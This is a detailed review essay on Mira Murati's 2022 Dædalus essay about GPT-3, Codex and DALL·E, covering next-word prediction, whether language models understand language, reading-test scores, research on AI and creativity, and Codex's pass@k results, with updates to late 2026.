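# Mira Murati's 2022 essay "Language &amp; Coding Creativity" on GPT-3 and Codex

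## The essay, its author and the models it describes

*Language & Coding Creativity* (2022) is a twelve-page essay by Ermira Murati, then a senior executive at the AI company OpenAI. It is mainly about GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020. A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, and people can use it for many language tasks. Murati argues that such models have begun to understand language, that writers, programmers and designers can use them as assistants, and that the models' makers must bring them closer to human values as they grow more capable. The essay came out some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, when few people outside the field had used a language model.

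"Language & Coding Creativity" appears on pages 156 to 167 of the Spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The issue, *AI & Society* (2022), contains twenty-five essays in ten sections. Its guest editor, James Manyika, had done AI research at Oxford and had just joined Google as a senior vice president. *Dædalus* publishes by invitation only. In *A Conversation with James Manyika on “AI & Society”* (Struntz, 2022), Manyika said he had looked for people at the frontier of their fields, public officials and humanists as well as scientists, and for a range of views on AI's progress. Murati writes as an insider for general readers. Her essay has no equations and reports no new experiments, but it includes several examples of the models' output.

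In *Getting AI Right*, the introduction to the *AI & Society* issue, Manyika notes that the journal had last devoted a volume to AI in 1988. In that volume, the philosopher Hilary Putnam asked why *Dædalus* did not wait until AI had achieved something. By 2022 Manyika could point to achievements, and he refers readers to Murati's essay for examples of language models producing prose, pictures and software. Her essay closes the section on language and reasoning, following Christopher Manning's essay on human language understanding and Yejin Choi's on common sense, a subject on which Murati concedes that GPT-3 is weak. The next section opens with Tobias Rees's essay on GPT-3 as a "philosophical laboratory" and Blaise Agüera y Arcas's on whether large language models understand us.

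### The author

Murati was born in Albania in 1988, trained as a mechanical engineer, and worked at Tesla and the start-up Leap Motion before joining OpenAI in 2018. (Her first name appears as "Ermira" over the essay, "Mira" in the issue's introduction and, by mistake, "Emira" on the cover.) The note at the end of the essay gives her post then as Senior Vice President of Research and Product. Altman (2022), in *OpenAI leadership team update*, announced on 5 May that she was becoming chief technology officer, the title by which most people later knew her, after eighteen months in charge of the company's research, product and partnership work.

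She held that post until September 2024, when, according to Quartz, she resigned after six and a half years at OpenAI. She had also run the company for three days in November 2023, when the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive and she was named interim chief (OpenAI, 2023). In February 2025 she and other former OpenAI employees founded Thinking Machines Lab, which she still heads. The company released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, according to *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use* (Ghaffary, 2026). *Inkling* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026) describes the company's mission as building AI that "extends human will and judgment". Four years earlier, Murati's essay had asked whether code was "a tool or an extension of the mind" and left the question open.

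Murati writes about these systems as one of their makers. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented Codex, the programming model to which the essay gives a paragraph and a figure, and lists Murati among its 58 authors. Five of the essay's eight endnotes point to OpenAI's own research, and all three figures draw on it. Even the passage about brain cells that respond to the actress Halle Berry cites an OpenAI article on artificial neural networks. The essay therefore offers almost no outside evidence for her claims, though this does not make them wrong.

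### Predicting the next word

Murati introduces prediction with the example of a person who walks into a room and says "I need a ____." Fairly few words would make sense in the blank, and even fewer if the room is a muddy kitchen. A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every item in its vocabulary. After "I need a" alone, it might give "break" 8 percent, "drink" 6 percent and "mop" almost zero (the figures are invented). If "There is mud all over the kitchen floor" came first, the probability of "mop" might rise to 40 percent.

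To write, the program picks one item, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next item. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a page. Because the draw is random, the same opening can lead to different results. One figure in Murati's essay, for example, shows eight attempts by Codex at a single programming problem.

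The items are tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. Murati speaks only of words, which is close enough for English prose but not for code, because so much of code is blank space. Chen and colleagues found GPT-3's tokens inefficient for this reason, so they added tokens that each stand for a run of spaces of a certain length. This let them represent code with about 30 percent fewer tokens.

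The model computes these probabilities through a long calculation, and the adjustable numbers in it are called parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, which start with arbitrary values. During training, a program feeds the network real text, compares its prediction at each place with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. People don't need to label the text, because it already contains the correct tokens.

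Murati misdefines "parameters" when she writes, "In a system like GPT-3, these blanks are known as parameters," referring to the gaps that the model fills in. A reader who trusted this sentence would conclude that GPT-3 has 175 billion blanks. Later in the essay she uses the term in its usual sense, saying that GPT-2, the previous model, has one and a half billion parameters and that GPT-3 is more than a hundred times bigger.

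There are two main ways to direct a trained model to a particular task. The simpler way is to write a prompt, which is text for the model to continue or answer. In Murati's example, a user writes that what follows is a poem on Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, in the style of Pablo Neruda, and GPT-3 writes the poem. A prompt can also include a few worked examples, such as three English sentences with their French translations, followed by a fourth sentence to translate. Researchers call this few-shot use, and it doesn't change the model's parameters. The other way is fine-tuning, in which a developer changes the parameters by training the model further on a narrower set of examples.

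### GPT-3, Codex and DALL·E

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". The transformer is a network design from 2017, and pre-training is the general training in next-word prediction that comes before any specialisation. OpenAI built the first GPT in 2018. The name GPT-3 can mean either the 175-billion-parameter model or the whole family of that generation, including smaller models. The ambiguity matters here because neither Codex nor DALL·E is an extended version of the 175-billion-parameter model.

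Chen and colleagues built Codex by fine-tuning GPT models on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. The largest of these models had 12 billion parameters, about a fifteenth as many as the largest GPT-3. The team collected the code in May 2020 from 54 million repositories. After filtering, they had 159 gigabytes of Python code, roughly four times the amount of text that Murati says GPT-2 was trained on.

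With that much code, the head start in ordinary language turned out to matter less than the researchers had expected. Models that began as GPTs learned faster, but the team saw no improvement in the end result over starting from nothing. This sits a little awkwardly with the essay, where Codex appears as the "next stage" of one general model's abilities. At least by this measure, the general training saved time and did not make a better programmer. A separate production version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers as they type. (OpenAI has since given the name Codex to a coding agent, which is a different product.)

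Murati describes DALL·E as a 12-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on pairs of texts and images, so that it can generate pictures from descriptions such as "an armchair in the shape of an avocado". The captions in her essay, however, credit the armchairs to a "DALL·E successor". According to a note at the front of *AI & Society*, whose inside covers show more of this model's pictures, it builds on both DALL·E and GLIDE. GLIDE is a diffusion model, which refines random noise into a picture, whereas a GPT generates one token at a time. The most striking illustrations in an essay about next-word prediction therefore probably owe a good deal to diffusion.

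### The course of the essay

Murati begins with the Neruda poem, which the blogger Samhan Salahuddin had published in 2021, and then turns to language and thought. Children learn to speak by absorbing patterns, without a grammar book. Charles Darwin called the drive to do so "the instinctive tendency to acquire an art". Adults speak well without being able to state the rules they follow, which raises the question of how anyone can teach a language to a machine if nobody can write out its rules.

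Her answer is prediction, which she traces to the Russian mathematician Andrey Markov. In 1913 Markov wrote out the first twenty thousand letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* and calculated how the preceding letters affect the chance that the next one is a vowel or a consonant. GPT-3 does something similar with words, on a scale too large to do by hand. Murati says that human speech "works this same way" and that GPT-3 understands the tasks people give it, but both claims are disputed.

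Murati then discusses how language software became more general. Earlier software needed human-labelled data and a separate model for each job, such as translating or suggesting grammar. In 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found that it had developed a "sentiment neuron" without being told to. They took this as a hint that good enough prediction leads to some understanding. The GPT models followed, and Murati expects such unified systems to be key to further AI research, because human-like intelligence depends on switching between tasks and applying knowledge from one field to another.

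The next and longest part of the essay covers the models' uses. A person with no experience can get a working web page by asking for a header image with an oak tree. A programmer who takes over a stranger's code, which Murati compares to continuing a half-finished novel, can ask Codex to describe what each part does. Designers can ask for avocado chairs. She is confident that this "does not put human designers out of a job". In her view, designers gain assistants for rote work, and small businesses gain abilities that only large organisations had. She also lists current uses, including searching legal texts, improving film scripts, grading tests and classifying the carbon footprint of purchases.

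Murati discusses the models' limitations briefly. She notes that GPT-3 comes close to human scores on a reading comprehension test, and expects larger models and data sets to narrow the gap. She then acknowledges that GPT-3 repeats itself and loses coherence in long passages, and that it has trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

The essay gives more space to the risks, which Murati introduces by noting that the Internet brought crime and misinformation along with its benefits. A model reflects the data it was trained on, so a health-care provider that trains one on a single group of patients may serve others badly. Automated text generation also removes a limit on spam, phishing and propaganda, which used to need people to write them. And the models always produce an answer, even a nonsensical one, when they should indicate that they can't answer. Murati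 then raises open questions about where the creator ends and the code begins, machines that write scientific papers, and companies that infer a customer's mood from an innocent exchange.

Near the end, Murati looks five years ahead and expects more competent models with uses "we simply cannot imagine today". She argues that they must also become more truthful and harmless, citing InstructGPT, OpenAI's attempt to train GPT-3 with human feedback. The essay ends with GPT-3's response to a request for a parting thought, a few sentences about tension between human and machine in creativity, which conclude that "we need to be ready to embrace it", meaning artificial intelligence.

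The essay does not describe staged release, in which a developer widens access to a model step by step and learns from each step before taking the next. Murati could have described it, since she was at OpenAI in 2019 when it held back the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), but her essay mentions GPT-2 only for its size and training data. Manyika told Struntz that the issue as a whole had also not fully explored the governance of AI itself, and mentioned safe and responsible deployment in particular. Readers need other sources to learn how OpenAI decided who could use GPT-3 and when.

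## Does predicting the next word amount to understanding language?

Murati states in the first line of her abstract that machines are "gaining understanding of language at a very rapid pace". She never sets out her argument for this in one place. Assembled from several pages, it runs roughly as follows:

1. People learn language by absorbing patterns, and they speak by choosing the word most likely to fit.
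2. Text has statistical patterns, as Markov showed in 1913, so a machine can learn to predict it.
3. The "sentiment neuron" of 2017 showed that a predictor can pick up a concept that nobody has labelled for it.
4. As OpenAI made its GPT models bigger, they got better at prediction and at all other language tasks.
5. So a network that predicts well enough "should have developed an understanding of language".

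Murati uses "understand" in three senses. Sometimes it means doing what someone asks, as when a user gives GPT-3 a task "and the system understands it". Elsewhere it means having some internal representation of what words mean, which is roughly what she claims for the 2017 network. She also suggests that models learn and use language as people do when she writes that human speech "works this same way". A good test score is evidence that a model can do a task, but a program might get that score in a way that has little to do with meaning. A model might also represent meanings but have learned them in a way no child would.

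### Patterns in Pushkin and in children

Markov was trying to settle an argument about probability, not to explain language. Another Russian mathematician, Pavel Nekrasov, had argued that the law of large numbers, by which averages stabilize as cases accumulate, applies only to events that don't influence one another. Because the law holds for social statistics, Nekrasov concluded that human acts must be independent, and therefore free. Markov answered with models in which each event depends on the one before and the law still holds. Letters were a good example, because a vowel is much less likely after another vowel than after a consonant. Markov presented the counts from *Eugene Onegin* to the Imperial Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg on 23 January 1913. They didn't improve anyone's understanding of the poem, according to American Scientist's *First Links in the Markov Chain* (2013),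 but they helped to found a new branch of probability theory.

Given a list of the vowels, someone who knows no Russian could make the same counts and use them to predict vowels better than chance. So text can be predicted a little without any understanding of it. Murati's case depends on what changes when the prediction becomes very good.

Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, a neighbouring essay in *Dædalus*, gives a clearer reason why something might change. A model guesses missing words better if it has learned grammar, connotation and facts about the world. For example, it can continue "Abraham Lincoln was born in" more accurately if it has stored the place and the year. Training keeps whatever improves the guesses, so a large network with enough text accumulates a great deal of knowledge.

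The comparison with people is the weakest premise. Murati says that GPT-3 "ingested about one trillion words from the Internet", and cites Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. The paper does mention nearly a trillion words, but as the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before filtering. The researchers cut their download from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes, or about 410 billion tokens, and added books, Wikipedia and other web pages. They then trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens from the mixture, so the model saw less than half of even the filtered archive. Since many tokens are only parts of words, her figure is more than three times too high. (In the next sentence she misuses "parameters" again. Her other figure, "hundreds of billions of different data points", is about right.)

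Someone talking nonstop at 150 words a minute would need nearly three thousand years to get through even the smaller amount of text. Agüera y Arcas (2022), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, takes the need for so much data as a sign that humans learn far more efficiently, and suggests several possible reasons: a different learning method in the brain, knowledge built in by evolution, other people who teach us, emotions, and having a body. Murati partly agrees. She notes that people also learn words by watching, smelling and touching, and only hopes that models given similar data will learn concepts in similar ways.

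### What the sentiment neuron showed

The 2017 experiment is the best evidence in her argument. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network for about a month on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It read text one byte at a time, which in English is one character, and predicted the next. The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer, and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers.

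The researchers then fed labelled reviews through the finished network and trained a simple classifier to tell good reviews from bad ones using those 4,096 numbers. The classifier, of a kind that tends to drop inputs it doesn't need, relied especially on one number. On IMDB film reviews, a cut-off on that number alone sorted positive from negative with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 92.9 percent for all 4,096 together. The number also affected what the network wrote. Fixing it at the positive end produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", while fixing it at the negative end produced mostly complaints about broken goods, with some cheerful sentences mixed in.

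The researchers used labels only to find out what the network had learned, so to that extent Murati reports the finding correctly. But they had picked product reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, and whether the customer is happy must be one of the most useful things to know when predicting a review. The network did much worse on other material. It did worse than earlier methods on a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning, which uses sentences like "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". On Yelp reviews of businesses, its accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples and ended slightly below that of a simple classifier that works from short word sequences. Radford and colleagues suggested that the network had learned little about hospitality or atmosphere from product reviews. One concept in one kind of text is a long way from "an understanding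 of language", though Murati says only that the finding "hinted" at it.

Later researchers looked inside the GPT models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment in the small version of GPT-2 as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many internal numbers. Several neurons contribute to it. One responds to "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate", and another to phrases like "however" when they follow something negative. A program that only counted pleasant and unpleasant words would miss both patterns.

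Finding a direction in a model's internal state does not show that the model uses it. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) reports a test of how such directions affect a model with half a billion parameters. The researchers moved the model's internal state slightly along a chosen direction and measured how much its judgement of a film review changed. After they removed noise from it, a direction for pleasant versus unpleasant emotion had more than three times the effect of the strongest of fifty random directions. Before the noise was removed, it had less effect than the strongest random one. A direction fitted to sentiment labels had the largest effect. The paper concludes that the model is sensitive to these directions, but explicitly does not claim that it normally relies on them.

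If understanding means having internal representations of concepts, Murati's hint has held up fairly well, at least for sentiment. It is harder to establish how much of a model's ordinary behaviour depends on those representations.

### Reading scores and scale

As evidence of task performance, Murati includes a chart of GPT-3's results on CoQA, a test with conversational questions about a passage. Answers are usually scored by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale of 0 to 100. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 85.0, within three points of people. Murati's caption is accurate, but in the text she writes that GPT-3 comes close to human comprehension "on complex reading tests", in the plural. Brown and colleagues tried five such tests, and GPT-3 did best on CoQA.

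| Test | What it involves | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned system, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | Free-form conversation about a passage | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Questions on a passage, some with no answer | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| RACE, high school | Multiple-choice English exams | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC | Dialogue between a student and a teacher | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic with facts in a passage | 36.5 | 89.1 |

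The RACE figures are percentages of correct answers, and the rest are F1 scores. On QuAC, GPT-3 scored 13 points below an early baseline that used ELMo, a language model from 2018. On RACE, Brown and colleagues say GPT-3 was 45 percent behind the best system, but the scores above put the gap at about 43 points.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages GPT-3. The other systems had trained on the test in question, typically with thousands of examples or more, whereas GPT-3 was given only as many as fit in a prompt. It was new for one model to be able to attempt all five tests, which supports what Murati says about general-purpose systems but isn't evidence of near-human reading.

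She also overstates the effect of scale when she writes that performance on "all other language tasks" kept rising with each larger model. Brown and colleagues report smooth improvement for *most* tasks. One exception was ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Every model smaller than the full GPT-3 scored at about chance on it, even when given examples. Another was WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the full model scored 49.4 percent on it, no better than chance.

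Perhaps no test bears more directly on understanding words than WiC, which Murati leaves out. The two weaknesses she names, rambling in long passages and trouble with the question about cheese in the fridge, both come from one paragraph of the GPT-3 paper. The next sentence of that paragraph reports the near-chance results on comparing words and sentences. Brown and colleagues thought the model's design might be the cause, since a GPT processes text only from left to right and these tasks require looking back and forth between two texts. If they were right, WiC exposed a fault in how GPT-3 processed text, and perhaps not a complete lack of word meanings.

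### Whether text alone can carry meaning

The most basic objection to Murati's conclusion would apply even if GPT-3 had passed every test. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made it in 2020, and Rees (2022) explains it at length in *Non-Human Words* before rejecting it. Bender and Koller distinguish form, such as marks on a page or sounds, from meaning, which they define as the relation between those forms and something outside language. They argue that a language model cannot learn this relation from any amount of text because it trains only on form.

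Rees replies that the idea of language as humans making meaning is little more than a century old. Ancient authors treated language as a route to the eternal order of things, and in the seventeenth century Descartes and Hobbes treated it as a tool for naming and ordering things. Rees prefers the structuralist view of the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, in which language is a system with its own internal logic and the speaker is incidental. GPT-3 would then be a working example of this theory. The history is interesting, but a recent idea can still be true. Saussure's structuralism is also only about a century old, so any objection to Bender and Koller's view based on its age would apply to Rees's as well.

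Manning answers them more directly by disputing the definition of meaning. He argues that a word's meaning comes from its network of connections to objects and other words, and that it comes in degrees. Someone who has held a *shehnai*, an Indian wind instrument, knows something of what the word means, but so does someone who has only heard that it resembles an oboe, or read a novel in which one appears at the entrance to a house before a wedding. By this standard, he says there is "no doubt" that language models learn meanings, though he considers these meanings often very incomplete and wants to add other kinds of data.

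Agüera y Arcas goes further and argues that statistics amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense". He reasons that if nobody can say how to tell real understanding from fake, we should drop the idea of fake understanding. One of his examples is Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf and wrote vividly about colours that she knew only through language. Pink made her think of a baby's cheek. Her case supports his argument only in part, because she had presumably touched a baby's cheek and so could connect some of her words to physical experience, which a model trained only on text cannot do. Sceptics may also be able to meet the demand for a falsifiable test, since experiments like those on sentiment directions provide evidence about what happens inside a model as well as how it behaves in conversation.

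These arguments concern models that learn from text alone. Murati, Manning and Agüera y Arcas expected developers to add images and sound, and developers have done so. Bender and Koller's argument does not apply in the same form to a model that has learned from photographs of taxis as well as the word "taxi".

Yejin Choi doubts the models on practical grounds. In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) writes that off-the-shelf language models "fall far short of robust commonsense intelligence" and that scale alone won't supply what is missing. On simple moral judgements about everyday situations, GPT-3 was right 52.3 percent of the time. Delphi, a model Choi's group trained on 1.7 million human judgements, was right between 80 and 92 percent of the time. But Choi also gives Murati some support. People seem to produce intuitive inferences as they speak, one word after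 another, without listing the alternatives, and Choi thinks language models are well suited to imitating this. Choi's colleagues had also used GPT-3 to generate a collection of commonsense facts that was larger, better and more diverse than the human-written one. So GPT-3 contained a good deal of commonsense knowledge but applied it unreliably.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Murati was too cautious when she expected larger models and data sets to bring GPT's successors "ever closer to human benchmarks". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The best public models succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person as long as 27 hours.

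Murati's other forecast, of uses nobody could imagine in 2022, runs until spring 2027. It's hard to see how such a forecast could be proved wrong, but one plausible example of such a use is leaving a model to do a day's work on its own. In her examples, a person asks for one thing at a time, such as a chair design or an explanation of some code.

She also asked, "How long until machines are writing scientific papers?" According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI had by October 2026 posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems, and withdrew three the next day over a sign error. Manning had expected models to keep lacking a human-level ability for careful logical reasoning, but that expectation has proved wrong, at least in mathematics.

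The same manuscripts are relevant to the first weakness Murati named, that GPT-3 lost coherence in long passages. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45 percent of them came with proof code that a computer can check. A checker rejects a proof if any step does not follow. Agüera y Arcas explained the problem well in 2022. He wrote that language models of that time had to "say the first thing that comes to mind", and that longer work would need inner dialogue and revision. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer, so the solution took more than the extra size and data that Murati had in mind.

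Current chatbots correctly answer that the cheese won't melt in the fridge. But the question has lost most of its value as a test, because it has been on the web since 2020 and the models train on text from the web.

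## Creativity and coding with a machine assistant

Murati never defines creativity, though the word is in her title. She comes closest when discussing the avocado armchair, which she calls "original creative output" because avocado chairs are hard to find elsewhere. She adds that the pictures keep the essential features of a chair and an avocado. A creative work in this sense is new, has a recognisable form and satisfies the request. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) similarly note in *Generative AI and Creativity*, a meta-analysis of 28 studies, that people often define creativity as novelty combined with effectiveness. Both definitions apply only to the finished work, so a machine can meet them without intending anything.

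### The poem and the armchair

By that standard, the poem on Maxwell's equations does fairly well. It addresses the equations as a lover would, praising their "graceful symmetry" and calling them poetry "written with light and electricity". The praise for symmetry is apt because electric and magnetic fields have nearly matching roles in the equations. The equations also describe how light travels through a vacuum. Other phrases, such as "the song of the Universe", would suit almost any branch of physics. Murati takes the poem as a sign that GPT-3 could "grasp aspects of" the equations, but the lines she quotes show only that it had learned which words tend to appear near them.

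Her second example, an ode to Planck's equations, has the short lines of Neruda's odes. Its mention of the photon is apt, since Planck's best-known formula gives a photon's energy. The poem ends by calling this "The equation / Of everything", which is wrong as physics, though exaggeration is common in odes.

Murati writes that GPT-3 could "independently generate" the Maxwell poem and that the user "only had to give GPT-3 a prompt". She doesn't say how many poems Salahuddin generated or whether he picked the best one. In *GPT 3*, the writer Gwern Branwen, who experimented with the model in June 2020, treats AI fiction and poetry as a matter of curation. Branwen read 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing. With GPT-3, about one in five was worth showing, perhaps even one in three, once the prompt was right, but finding the right prompt also took work. Branwen reports that better prompts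 raised GPT-3 above 70 percent on WiC, a test of word meanings on which OpenAI's researchers had found it no better than chance.

Slightly later models could satisfy ordinary readers without such selection. For *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery had GPT-3.5 imitate ten well-known poets and used the first poems it produced. The 1,634 people asked to tell these from real poems by the same poets were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suspect that non-expert readers liked the AI poems because they were easier to understand. The "directness" Murati admires in the Maxwell poem may be the same quality.

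However, a person came up with the idea of an avocado armchair. The pairing was already in the prompt, as was that of Neruda and Maxwell, though Murati credits the model with originality because avocado chairs are rare. The model, a successor to DALL·E, did have to work out what such a chair might look like. This is a real contribution, and Murati is right that most people would struggle to do it on the spot. She also says that the designs meet the constraints of a chair's function, but a picture can show only that a chair looks fit to sit on.

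### Tool, assistant or author

Murati describes the machine's part in several ways that don't fit together well. She asks whether code is "a tool", which would mean the user makes the choices and the machine carries them out. She promises designers "a team of assistants" who can take over whole pieces of work. But she also says that GPT-3 wrote its poem "in its own voice", and she gives it the last word, as if it were an author. Elsewhere she treats the people who train the models as the authors. She never settles what role this leaves for the person who wrote the prompt.

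Chen and colleagues, including Murati, had treated Codex as a tool. They compared it to automatic suggestions in a document editor, where the finished work still counts as the user's.

Most research has studied AI as something between a tool and an assistant. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that the person in these experiments usually stays responsible for the whole task while the AI supplies suggestions or continuations. Because AI systems can now run most of a writing process themselves, the paper instead places a person at different stages of an otherwise automated process to see how this affects the creativity and diversity of the results.

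Murati mainly argues that designers will keep their jobs because machine assistants do only the rote work and leave judgement and invention to people, and that non-specialists will gain skills they lacked.

### What assistance does to creative work

*Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, provides some direct support for the claim about rote work. It describes a study in which AI took over repetitive early steps and employees concentrated on harder creative problems, though how much they benefited depended on their skill. The review also supports the claim about non-specialists, reporting that AI help brought the largest gains to less creative writers and, in customer support, to less experienced workers.

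But proposing designs for an armchair is arguably the inventive part of the job, not the rote part, and when the machine does it, the person is left to choose among the results. Judging Murati's argument therefore requires knowing what happens when machines supply ideas.

Holzner and colleagues measured this with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a correction for small samples. Their 28 studies had 8,214 participants, who did tasks such as writing stories, inventing products and thinking of unusual uses for a brick. People with AI help outperformed people without it (*g* = 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI help did better than about 61 percent of people without it. AI working alone performed about as well as people (*g* = −0.05). Ideas people produced with AI were much less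 diverse (*g* = −0.86).

Holzner and colleagues conclude that AI can support human creativity rather than replace it. The three figures don't quite establish this, because none of them compares people using AI with AI alone. An employer deciding whether to keep a designer would want that comparison. The models also ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and the search for studies ended in May 2025, so the tie between AI and people is weak evidence of how current models would compare.

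The loss of diversity is the largest of the three effects and the one Murati doesn't consider. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises several experiments that found it. In one set, by Moon, Green and Kushlev, human essays added about two to eight times as much to the diversity of a collection as essays by GPT-4. In another, by Doshi and Hauser, readers rated AI-assisted stories as more creative, but the stories resembled one another more, which a writer looking at their own improved story would have no reason to notice.

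*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote metaphors without AI, with ideas from AI, or with AI refining their own ideas. When AI supplied the ideas, the metaphors were less diverse as a group, and non-native speakers no longer contributed detectably more variety than native speakers. When AI only refined the writers' ideas, the variety remained.

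Murati says designers will be free to focus on "curating and improving on good ideas or developing their own". This experiment separates the two activities. Curating the machine's ideas makes everyone's work more alike, but developing their own ideas and letting the machine polish them seems to avoid this. AI-supplied ideas also raised individual writers' ratings, so each writer has a reason to use them even though this is worse for the group.

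*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, however, finds that creators who adopted text-to-image models contributed novel ideas faster than those who didn't. A small group produced most of the new ideas after the release of Midjourney, a commercial model, but the contributors became more varied after the release of Stable Diffusion, an open-source model. Creators chose whether to adopt these tools, though, so the adopters may have been more inventive to begin with.

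Murati's conclusion about jobs wouldn't follow even if all her premises were true. If a machine takes over half of a designer's work, a studio can produce twice as much or employ half as many designers. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that after the release of ChatGPT, freelancers in writing-related occupations on the platform Upwork got about 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 percent less than those in less exposed occupations. These losses are small, but they followed the release of an early model, and freelancers are easier to drop than employees.

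### Eight answers from Codex

Murati presents the Codex example more candidly than the poem, because she includes the failures. She reprints eight attempts at each of two problems, with both the problems and the answers chosen at random by Chen and colleagues. Codex got one attempt right at splitting a string of words "separated by commas or spaces" into a list, and three right at deciding whether a number is prime.

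Four of the five wrong prime programs treat 1 as prime, although the prompt gives 1 as an example of a number that isn't. The fifth contains only a note to write the program later. One of the wrong word-splitting programs handles both examples in the prompt but adds an empty word to the list wherever two spaces come together.

"Correct" here means that a program passed a set of automatic tests, but the word-splitting program marked correct has a bug. Under the instructions, commas separate words just as spaces do. The program instead deletes commas and splits the text only at spaces, so it turns "red,green" into "redgreen". The tests evidently didn't include such a case.

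To measure success over several attempts, Chen and colleagues used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers passes the tests. If a model has written n answers and c of them pass, then:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the fraction is the chance that all k chosen answers are wrong. For word splitting, n is 8 and c is 1, so pass@1 is 12.5 percent. Of the 70 possible sets of four answers, 35 contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is 50 percent. For the prime problem, pass@1 is 37.5 percent. Only 5 of the 70 sets contain only wrong answers, so pass@4 is about 93 percent.

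Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, so the researchers generated 200 for each of 164 problems. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex had probably seen the solutions to published ones. With one attempt per problem, Codex solved 28.8 percent and GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts, Codex solved 70.2 percent according to the paper's abstract, or 72.3 percent according to its results table.

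The higher figure assumes that someone can recognise the right answer among a hundred. The researchers tested this on a version of Codex they had trained further on correct programs. At least one of its hundred answers passed on 77.5 percent of the problems. When they picked the single answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it passed on 44.5 percent.

The judgement that Murati leaves to people included checking the machine's work. A programmer can do this by writing tests. Murati says these models open up the field to people who can't program, but they are the least able to check the results. Chen and colleagues warned that code that looks right but isn't could particularly affect novices.

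### From single functions to whole programs

Murati also writes that Codex "can scan millions of lines of code" and describe to a programmer what each section does. The paper she cites, by Chen and colleagues, doesn't support this. Codex was trained on hundreds of millions of lines, but a model of that generation could process only a few thousand tokens at a time. Chen and colleagues also found it hard to get Codex to describe code, so they trained a separate model to describe single, self-contained functions. They graded 1,640 of its descriptions by hand and found about 20 percent correct. Some descriptions left out an important detail, and in others the model guessed the function's purpose from its name. The model also produced remarks of the kind programmers leave in their code, such as "I just found this function online".

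Codex also had trouble with long instructions. The researchers built tasks by chaining simple steps, such as putting text into lower case and removing every third character. Each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two or three, whereas a human programmer who can chain two steps can also chain ten.

Murati says that Codex saves programmers "countless hours". Chen and colleagues were more cautious, noting that engineers spend much of their time on work other than writing code. They also warned that tools which produce more but sloppier code could create an "illusion of increased efficiency", with the time saved writing code spent on reviews and testing instead. METR found a similar illusion in a randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with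 AI allowed on only some of the tasks. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

The tools in that trial are now well out of date. Programmers today use agents, models that work through a job in many steps, running programs and correcting their own mistakes. Jarred Sumner, in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. Translation is a favourable case, because the old program shows exactly what the new one must do. Still, what Murati wrote about Codex in 2022 fairly describes what coding agents can do in 2026.

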